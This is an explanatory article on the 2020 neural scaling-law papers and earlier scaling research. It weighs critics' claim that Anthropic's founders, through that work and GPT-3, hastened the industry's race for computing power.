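# Anthropic's founders, neural scaling laws and the race for computing power

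## What is a scaling law, and what are Anthropic's founders accused of?

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that predicts how far a language model's error will fall as its builders make it larger, train it on more text or use more computing power. In January 2020, a group of researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published a set of such equations. Several of them then led the development of GPT-3, a much larger language model than OpenAI's earlier ones, and within about a year they left to found Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Critics say that the equations, demonstrated by GPT-3, showed investors and rival laboratories what they could gain from more computing power, and that the race to build ever larger models therefore began sooner than it would otherwise have started.

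Spending in that race has grown a lot. GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025). Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

### How a language model learns

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so are the predictions.

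Suppose the training text contains the words "the cat sat on the mat". The model receives everything before the last word and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.1, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The training program then works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process over billions of tokens. A scaling law predicts the average loss, usually on text kept out of training. An average loss of 2.3 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

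A model with lower loss predicts text better and tends to do better at other language tasks too. But the equation forecasts only the loss, not whether the model will be able to draft a contract or write working software.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that all this adjusting takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations, or FLOP. Researchers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the model in the example needs about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

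### What a power law looks like

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Take an invented case in which every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the loss by 0.9:

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 |

On ordinary graph paper these points make a curve that drops quickly and then seems to go flat, so someone looking at it might well conclude that more compute had stopped helping. On logarithmic axes, each tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance across, each 10% cut in the loss covers the same distance down, and the points fall on a straight line. If L is loss and C is compute, the relationship is L = 4 × C^(−0.046). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log 4 − 0.046 log C, the equation of a line with a slope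 of −0.046.

On this line, halving the loss takes nearly four million times as much compute. But a laboratory that has paid for the first three rows of the table can predict the fourth before paying for it, provided the line stays straight. Mathematics doesn't guarantee that a fitted line will continue past its last measured point, so Big Technology fairly describes the scaling laws as "really more of an observation". The charge against the founders is mostly about the forecast. Investors are easier to persuade when they can estimate the return on a computer cluster in advance.

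### Who the founders are

Anthropic had seven founders or eight, depending on the list. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the prospectus names seven people as members of the entity that will hold 50.1% of the votes: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos adds that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is "often referred to as a co-founder" but is not a member. The Chinese-language World Journal's *Anthropic 8天王 主導AI與金山未來* (2026), relaying the San Francisco Chronicle, counts him as an overlooked eighth founder. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) calls Mann a co-founder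 but gives the total as seven. Although Mann is not in the group that will control the company, he belongs among the founders in an account of who did what in 2020, because he is listed second on the GPT-3 paper, after Brown.

The founders' roles at OpenAI differed a lot, as did their shares of the scaling work. Dario Amodei joined in 2016 to work on AI safety and rose to vice president of research. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, was never a full-time employee. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes him as a research consultant who contributed to GPT-3, and Clark as a former journalist who joined in 2016 to work in communications and became policy director.

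Brown was on the technical staff in 2016, left for Google DeepMind, and returned in 2018 as research engineering lead, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. The prospectus credits him with responsibility for the engineering of GPT-3, according to *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic* on the Greek news site iefimerida. Olah joined the technical staff in 2018 after three years at Google Brain. He studies interpretability, or what goes on inside neural networks, and the accusation applies least to him. Less is on record about McCandlish. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, a profile on an aggregator site, lists him as a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, working on scaling laws.

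Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the January 2020 paper. They make up a majority of Anthropic's founders if the company had seven, or half if it had eight.

### From the transformer to Anthropic

- June 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI builds its GPT models. In the same month Dario Amodei and Brown co-author a paper on training AI systems from human preferences.
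- 2018: OpenAI releases the first GPT.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and holds back the full model for about nine months.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- During 2019: Several of the future founders work out their scaling laws, by the company's own account in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).
- January 2020: They and their OpenAI colleagues publish the equations.
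- May 2020: OpenAI posts the GPT-3 paper. In June it begins to offer outside developers access to the model.
- December 2020: The Amodeis, Clark, Olah and others leave OpenAI.
- Early 2021: They set up Anthropic, in January according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* and in February according to Observer.

Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI before the equations were public, so their publication cannot have prompted the investment. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that Bill Gates was the last holdout on the Microsoft side and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 persuaded him. She also reports that the equations influenced when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. If the cost of a competitive model was going to keep rising predictably, anyone who wanted to start a rival had to do it soon.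 One of those who left told her "we're on a clock".

### The charge and the reply

Most of the critics' story comes from Hao. In her account, Dario Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible while holding back its release. He wanted to use ten thousand Nvidia chips at once for GPT-3, when a model that used a few dozen was considered large, and colleagues who preferred a more gradual approach lost the argument. Hao then describes the interest GPT-3 stirred among researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and the big Chinese technology companies. But she criticizes OpenAI as a whole, and her book gives at least as much weight to Sam Altman's fundraising and Ilya Sutskever's enthusiasm for large transformers as to anything Anthropic's future founders did.

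A critic from within the AI safety movement uses the same material to accuse the founders. He argues that people who wanted time to make AI safe should not have published a method for making it more capable, and that in doing so they acted as accelerationists, whatever they intended. He says his case is one-sided and skips nuances. He also dates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when OpenAI presented it at a conference, but the company had posted it in May. The error is minor, but it wrongly places the paper after the commercial release.

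Other critics have made related complaints but not this charge. In a paper published in March 2021, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors asked how big a language model ought to be. A dispute over the draft had already ended her employment at Google in December 2020. They objected to the harms of size, not to anyone's role in revealing its benefits. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He told reporters that Amodei thinks AI is too frightening for anyone but Anthropic to build. Amodei called that an outrageous lie when Big Technology asked him about it.

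The charge comes apart into four claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. The work revealed something that few people believed. Hao reports that many researchers inside OpenAI doubted that GPT-3 would work at all. On the other side, Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen "very smooth trends" in speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in 2014. Anthropic's wording pulls both ways, since it says that its founders made an existing idea precise and, a few lines later, refers to "the discovery of scaling laws".

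2. The work made large spending easier to justify. Here the critics can cite the company itself. Anthropic writes that the future founders led the effort to train GPT-3 "justified in part by these results". That is good evidence for one project inside one laboratory, to which OpenAI gave 50 to 60% of its computing power. It doesn't tell us what moved anybody outside.

3. Rival laboratories and funders moved because of it. Most of Hao's evidence on this point concerns GPT-3 as a working product and, later, ChatGPT. Publishing an equation and building a model are separate acts, and a rival's reaction to the model is not yet evidence that the equation had any effect.

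4. The spending came earlier than it otherwise would have. This is the counterfactual claim, and it carries most of the blame. The safety critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He offers no calculation, and the guess covers the whole company, not the eight people who went on to Anthropic.

The first three claims could all be true and the last one false, if another laboratory would have found and published the same equations a few months later. The last claim could also be true even if one of the others is false. Perhaps the equations persuaded hardly anyone, and GPT-3 alone brought the spending forward.

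Hao writes that GPT-3 was "massively accelerating a trend toward ever-larger models", so she accepts that the trend already existed. She also finds that no other company put money into scaling without reservation until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after the founders had left. If she is right, executives at rival companies had access to the equations and GPT-3 for more than two years without changing course, which weakens the claim that the work influenced them. But their reluctance also makes it harder to believe that someone else was about to spend the money anyway.

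The founders' argument, as far as Anthropic has published it, is that the trend was already visible, because larger systems had been doing consistently better since the mid-2010s and, before anyone fitted a law to the trend, the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Critics also attribute to the founders the claim that another well-funded laboratory would soon have followed the same trend even without their paper.

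## What did the 2020 scaling-laws paper find?

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) presented equations for predicting how much a language model would improve with more compute, and how to divide that compute between a larger model and more text. They trained models of many sizes, most of them small, and fitted curves to the results. Loss fell along smooth power laws as model size, dataset size and compute grew, while the shape of the network had little effect. They concluded that the best use of extra compute was to train a much larger model on modestly more text.

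### The experiment

The models were mostly transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and passes it through a stack of layers. With the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues normally used, a transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of the full GPT-2, has about 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. The smallest model had 768 parameters, the number the formula gives for a single layer of width 8.

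These counts leave out the embedding parameters, most of which form a lookup table that turns each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The table is a small part of a large network, but in a network with two layers and a width of 128, it has about 6.4 million entries, compared with 0.4 million parameters everywhere else. Networks with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when Kaplan and colleagues counted the table, but the curves merged into one when they left it out.

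The text came from WebText2, an enlarged version of OpenAI's earlier collection of web pages. OpenAI gathered the pages by following links posted on Reddit up to October 2018 that had at least three points from users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The collection held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the researchers set aside 660 million tokens for measuring the loss. They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, to see whether the results held for text that Reddit users hadn't chosen.

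They then varied one thing at a time. To test the effect of size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset. To test the effect of data, they trained one network with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 on subsets of the text, from 22 million tokens upwards, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. To test the effect of shape, they kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the balance between layers and width. They also varied the batch size (the number of tokens the program processes before it adjusts the parameters) and the context length, which was normally 1,024 tokens. They used the same source of training text and the same vocabulary throughout.

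Most training runs lasted 250,000 updates of 524,288 tokens each. That is about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through WebText2. At six operations per parameter per token, training the largest model for that long takes about 14 petaflop/s-days. The equations' predictions for much larger compute budgets were therefore extrapolations.

### Three laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one equation for each of the three things a laboratory can increase:

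- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of non-embedding parameters and the model has as much text and training time as it can use.
- Data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and the model is large enough not to be the bottleneck.
- Compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days and the laboratory divides it in the best way between size and data.

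In each equation, L is the average loss per token on unseen text, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The exponent sets the slope of the line on logarithmic axes. The large constant is the value at which the equation would give a loss of 1. It has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the text is split into tokens. The first equation gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion.

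Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20% and ten times the compute by 11%. Compute has the smallest exponent partly because it is split between training a larger model and using more data, so ten times the compute allows for a model much less than ten times larger.

The evidence is weakest for the data law, which was measured across little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for the parameter law and eight for the compute law. Power laws fitted the results much better than logarithms did. The loss on the other collections of text was slightly higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel with it, so the pattern wasn't specific to pages linked from Reddit.

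### Why the shape of the network hardly mattered

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of layer width to number of layers by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A network with six layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48-layer shape. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated clearly from the trend.

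The type of network did affect performance. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on more of the preceding text.

Researchers still disagree about how much a model's shape matters. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, a preprint based on 30 networks, report that at about 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model's. At a loss near 2, that difference is slightly larger than the improvement the 2020 law predicts from doubling the number of parameters, so shape may matter somewhat more than the early results suggested. But 0.12 nats is small compared with the improvement possible from increasing a model's size by several orders of magnitude. The 2020 finding on shape was arguably as useful to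 a rival laboratory as the equations, because it implied that a laboratory with a transformer could get most of the improvement by making it bigger, without first finding a better arrangement of its parts.

### Size and data together

Each single law assumes that nothing else is holding the model back. In practice a large model on a small dataset overfits, which means that it learns the peculiarities of its training text and stops improving on anything else. Kaplan and colleagues covered this case with one equation for both quantities:

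L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N is 0.076 and α_D is 0.103, with N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. These values differ a little from those above because the researchers fitted all four together. When the dataset is very large, D_c / D approaches zero and the equation reduces to the law for parameters. It reduces to the law for data when the model is very large, because the other term approaches zero.

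For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text, the equation gives a loss of 2.31. If the model is ten times larger and the amount of text stays the same, the loss falls to 2.09. If the text also grows by a factor of 5.5, the loss falls to 1.94. That factor is 10^0.74, where 0.74 is the ratio of the two exponents. To keep overfitting at the same level, data has to grow as the 0.74 power of model size. Because data can grow more slowly than the model, the researchers suspected that "big models may be more important than big data."

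The equation fitted well except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where the model went through all the text in only 40 updates.

### How to spend a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. A very small model soon learns nearly everything it can, so the remaining compute barely improves it. A very large model runs out of compute when its training has hardly begun. The size that gives the lowest loss is somewhere in between.

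Kaplan and colleagues looked for it in two ways. They went through the measured training curves and noted, at each level of compute, which size of model had the lowest loss. They also fitted an equation to the curves themselves:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The term with N is the loss the model would reach if it were trained forever, and the term with S is the extra loss from stopping sooner. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer updates, so S depends on N, and calculus gives the N that minimizes the sum. The best model size calculated this way grows as compute to the power 0.71, close to the 0.73 measured directly.

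The number of parameters times the number of tokens must grow in proportion to compute, so their exponents add up to 1. Parameters grow as compute to the power 0.73, and tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Almost all the extra text can go into larger batches, which many chips process in parallel. The number of successive updates grows only as compute to the power 0.03, so scaling up would take more chips but hardly any more training time.

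Now multiply the budget by ten. The best number of parameters rises by 10^0.73, or 5.4 times. The number of tokens rises by 10^0.27, or 1.9 times, and 5.4 × 1.9 is about 10. The loss changes by a factor of 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Starting from the values that the researchers give for one petaflop/s-day, the same step repeats like this:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Best number of parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
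|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 |

Compute here means the minimum needed to reach the given loss when training with very small batches. Practical runs use larger batches to save time and need about twice as much.

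The returns are predictable, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, but they diminish. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days adds 9 petaflop/s-days and lowers the loss by 0.29, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 9,000 and lowers it by 0.20. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since 2 to the power 1/0.050 is 2²⁰.

Researchers usually trained a model until its loss was close to the lowest it could reach, say within 2%, but Kaplan and colleagues calculated that they should stop about 10% above it. This approach reaches the same final loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. The model size can be approximate, because a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute.

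*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, tested the loss forecast by extending the compute trend two more orders of magnitude, and reported only slight departures from it. That supports the prediction of how far the loss would fall, but it doesn't establish that 0.73 and 0.27 were the best way to divide the budget, because a model can stay close to the trend even if a different split would have lowered its loss further.

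### Where the authors expected the laws to fail

Natural language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. The 2020 equations don't include this limit. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the lines must eventually flatten, although they saw no sign of it in their measurements.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that its own laws contradict each other at large enough scales. If a laboratory follows the paper's advice on budgets, its training data grows only in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. Under the data law, loss is proportional to data to the power −0.095. Together, these mean that once data is the bottleneck, loss can fall only in proportion to compute to the power of about −0.03. The compute law has loss falling faster, in proportion to compute to the power −0.050, so with enough compute it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows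 for a model of any size.

They put the crossing near 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, and warned that the position could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The obvious interpretation was that at least one of the laws breaks down by then. More boldly, they also conjectured that a model at the crossing has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the inherent unpredictability of language. The weak point was their split of compute between parameters and data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate.

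Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain why the laws held, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They also admitted that they might have failed to tune some setting that mattered, which was a fair worry. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't see a law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

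### Does a lower loss make a more useful model?

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss leads to better results on relevant language tasks, which was the most important gap for anyone thinking of paying for a larger model. They also suspected that a smooth curve could hide sudden gains, and compared it to the growth of an economy, which doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

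Later research justifies the caution. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on individual tasks closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and worsens on a few.

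Loss still matters, though. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities. But it is hard to know beforehand which abilities will appear at which loss. An investor who relied on the 2020 equations could therefore estimate a model's loss, but still had to guess what the model would do for customers.

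### Images, video and mathematics

In the January paper, Kaplan and colleagues studied only text and guessed that other kinds of data would behave in the same way. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested that guess in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* in October 2020. They turned images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems into sequences of tokens and trained transformers to predict the next token. The images came from a set of about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 pixels, with some compressed versions at 64 × 64. The video came to about 100 hours, and a program generated the mathematics problems.

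The loss again followed a power law, but this time they could see a floor:

L = L_∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

L_∞ is the part of the loss that remains at any scale. They interpreted it as an estimate of how unpredictable the data is. The rest, which they called the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. x can stand for parameters, compute or data, and x₀ and α vary by type of data.

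| Kind of data | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 32% | 0.69 |
| Text, from earlier work | none found | 10% (of the whole loss) | 0.73 |

Text, which looks much slower than the rest, can't be compared with them fairly because nobody could yet estimate the lowest loss it could reach. The 10% for text therefore applies to all of the loss, including any part that can never be removed.

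Henighan and colleagues were surprised that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data (last column). The advice to use extra compute mainly for larger models therefore seemed to be general. But the experiments came from the same group and used similar methods, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.50 for both text and vision. Henighan and colleagues also found the contradiction between the data and compute laws again, this time with images, and suggested that the balance between model size and data might eventually have to change.

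They also took models that had learned to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to identify what each picture showed. Accuracy kept improving along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on predicting images had nearly reached its floor. A tiny further gain in prediction could evidently carry a lot of information about what was in the picture, so a flattening loss curve was not by itself a reason to stop scaling.

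On mathematics problems harder than any in the training set, larger models did better, but only because they had reached a lower loss on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

In an appendix, they asked models from the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Medium-sized ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the larger ones distinguished the two presidents. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, much as the January paper had suggested it might.

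### From text to code

By the end of 2020, the usual way to make a language model good at a specialised task was to train it first on a lot of general text (pre-training) and then on a small amount of specialised data (fine-tuning). In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much specialised data pre-training could replace. They compared models trained only on Python code with models pre-trained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on Python. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the additional Python the first group would have needed to reach the same loss as the second.

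When Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is again the number of parameters. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Pre-training was worth about 300 million additional characters, or 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. The fitted equation gives a multiple of about 470 for this example, so its estimates have the right order of magnitude but can be off by a factor of two.

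Because 0.38 is about twice 0.18, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. Models trained from scratch stopped improving when the data ran out, however large they were, while pre-trained models kept improving with size. A big general model can therefore be valuable in fields where data is expensive. For a company that sells access to such a model, this may matter more than a lower loss on web pages.

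Hernandez and colleagues checked whether stray Python in the general text could account for the effect. They added Python amounting to 0.3% of the total. If the original text had contained enough Python to explain the results, the addition should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but that amount increased 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the benefit came from learning ordinary text.

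Pre-training could also do harm when plenty of Python was available. Small pre-trained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even after 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. The researchers called this ossification, as if pre-training had left the model less able to adapt, though they thought that better tuning might fix it and that larger models might not have the problem. They had tested only the step from English to Python and had not examined how the amount of pre-training text affects the result, so *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) takes up the question again.

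### Who did the work

Each paper lists its authors' contributions, so the founders' shares of the work are fairly clear. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research for the January 2020 paper. Brown worked with Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford on the transformer code. Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project." Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess prepared the text datasets with Radford, and Tom Henighan ran the comparison with LSTMs. Clark and Olah were not authors, but Kaplan and colleagues thank them for discussions and comments on drafts.

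Kaplan and McCandlish also led the October work. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments, directed the overall analysis and wrote the paper. Henighan handled images and video, and Mor Katz handled captioned pictures. Brown and Mann were among six people who built the code for training large transformers. According to the statement in Henighan and colleagues, Amodei "advocated for a broad study of scaling laws for generative modeling."

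Danny Hernandez did most of the experiments, analysis and writing for the transfer paper. Kaplan advised him from the start and helped with the analysis, and McCandlish oversaw the project and produced the dataset. Amodei and Brown appear only among those thanked for feedback. The title page lists OpenAI as the institution, although several of the founders had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out.

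Daniela Amodei does not appear as an author or in the acknowledgements of any of the three papers. If publishing the equations was a mistake, Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei bear the most direct responsibility among the founders. Dario Amodei guided the first study and pressed for the second.

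## How much of this was known before 2020?

Several groups had already found that neural networks improve predictably with scale. Researchers at Baidu published power laws for four kinds of task in 2017. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, a mostly academic team published an equation that covered model size and data together. In the OpenAI paper, Kaplan and colleagues added a law for compute, a much wider range of model sizes and an empirical rule for dividing a compute budget. The founders are therefore right that the trend was visible, although their own work helped make it so. There is much less evidence that the people who controlled large budgets believed in the trend.

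### What the founders have written

Anthropic dates the idea to the mid-2010s, when "some of us noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter". The future founders then guessed that total training compute mattered most, and in 2019 some of them expressed the guess in equations. Kaplan (2023), *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, repeated this history almost word for word for US senators that December, but changed "some of us noticed" to "we discovered", a stronger claim.

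Neither account answers the charge that the work sped up the race. Both warn against safety research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but the warning concerns Anthropic's future choices, not the 2020 equations. Neither account makes the argument, which critics attribute to the founders, that another laboratory would soon have done the same work.

Anthropic also writes that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That policy makes sense only if publication affects the pace of progress, in which case the January 2020 paper presumably affected it too.

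The founders came closer to the critics' position in Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. All eight people on the longer list of founders are among its authors. They write that the combination of predictable performance and useful abilities in large models "drives rapid development of such models". They present this as an observation about the industry and don't discuss their own part in it.

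Ganguli and colleagues also credit Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) with noticing the pattern first, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Joel Hestness and his co-authors worked at Baidu, Dario Amodei's former employer. Ganguli and colleagues describe the work slightly inaccurately as a study of model size, when the Baidu team mainly varied the amount of training data.

### A billion words in 2001

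The idea that more data could matter as much as a better method is older than modern neural networks. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while researchers still compared their methods on a million words or fewer. They chose the simple task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". No one had to label the correct answers, because well-edited text already contains them, so they could train several learning methods on orders of magnitude more text than anyone had used for the task.

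Hestness and colleagues reported that the collection contained a billion words and that the average error appeared to fall as a power law. They also estimated that, for two of the methods, the model size needed to fit the text grew as the 0.72 power of the amount of text.

Theorists had also expected power laws. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and others used methods from statistical physics to predict that a learning system's error should fall as a power of the number of examples it sees, with an exponent of −0.5, −1 or −2 depending on the assumptions. With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data halves the error. In real applications, error fell much more slowly than these exponents predicted.

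### Baidu's power laws

Hestness and colleagues took strong existing models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics processor (GPU) time.

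In every field the error fell along a power law once the training set was large enough. The exponents show how much each field gains from data:

| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, share misclassified | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech, characters wrong | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation, tokens wrong | −0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
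| Language modelling by character, loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word, loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Language modelling gave the most regular curves and the smallest returns. Someone who read these results in 2017 could have concluded that language was the most predictable field to scale up and also the most expensive.

A better network design lowered the whole line but had little effect on its slope. Hestness and colleagues compared two different kinds of recurrent network, which read text one step at a time, and got almost the same exponent for predicting words. This is consistent with the OpenAI group's later finding that a transformer's shape hardly affects its performance.

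The two groups disagreed about how much data a larger model needs. For Baidu's main word models, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so a model ten times larger was the best size for about 28 times as much text. It needed only 5.5 times as much under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues gave for avoiding overfitting, and they noted the contradiction themselves. A laboratory that planned a large model from Baidu's figures would have put far more effort into collecting text than one that used Kaplan's rule.

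Hestness and colleagues pointed out that a laboratory could use their curves to estimate the compute needed to reach a target accuracy, and that each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable improvement. However, they did not plot error against compute.

Two years later, part of the same team made that estimate in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). They asked experts which accuracies they would like to reach, then used the curves to calculate how much data and how large a model each would require. Reaching those accuracies would take 33 to 971 times as much data as the best existing systems used, and models 6.6 to 456 times as large. They wrote that models would "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters", as GPT-3 soon did with 175 billion. But they estimated that training would take "decades to centuries on current systems".

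"Beyond Human-Level Accuracy" (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) gave hardware designers advice based on recurrent networks. These networks process text in order, which makes the work hard to spread over many chips, and the largest would have needed 8 to 100 times the memory of a chip at the time. Kaplan and colleagues used transformers and found that nearly all the extra computation could run in parallel, which made models of similar size look feasible within months.

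### What Amodei could have seen at Baidu

Published work supports Amodei's claim to have noticed the trend early. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognition system. According to Hestness and colleagues, that paper showed that the error of a model with 68 million parameters fell as a power law as the training data grew. Hestness and colleagues used the Deep Speech 2 design and its 11,940 hours of speech in their own experiments, and Gregory Diamos co-wrote both the 2016 paper and theirs. So the first careful measurement of the pattern came partly out of a project Amodei had worked on, though he was at OpenAI by the time it was published.

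The Baidu results also reached people outside the research community. *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a review reprinted by KDnuggets, suggested that the results "could even impact company strategies in some cases". The reviewer had found the study in a quarterly summary of AI news by Nathan Benaich, a technology investor. Hestness also presented the work at an industry conference. According to the programme published by O'Reilly, a co-organiser, Baidu's lab wanted more data and compute to put more accurate models into products.

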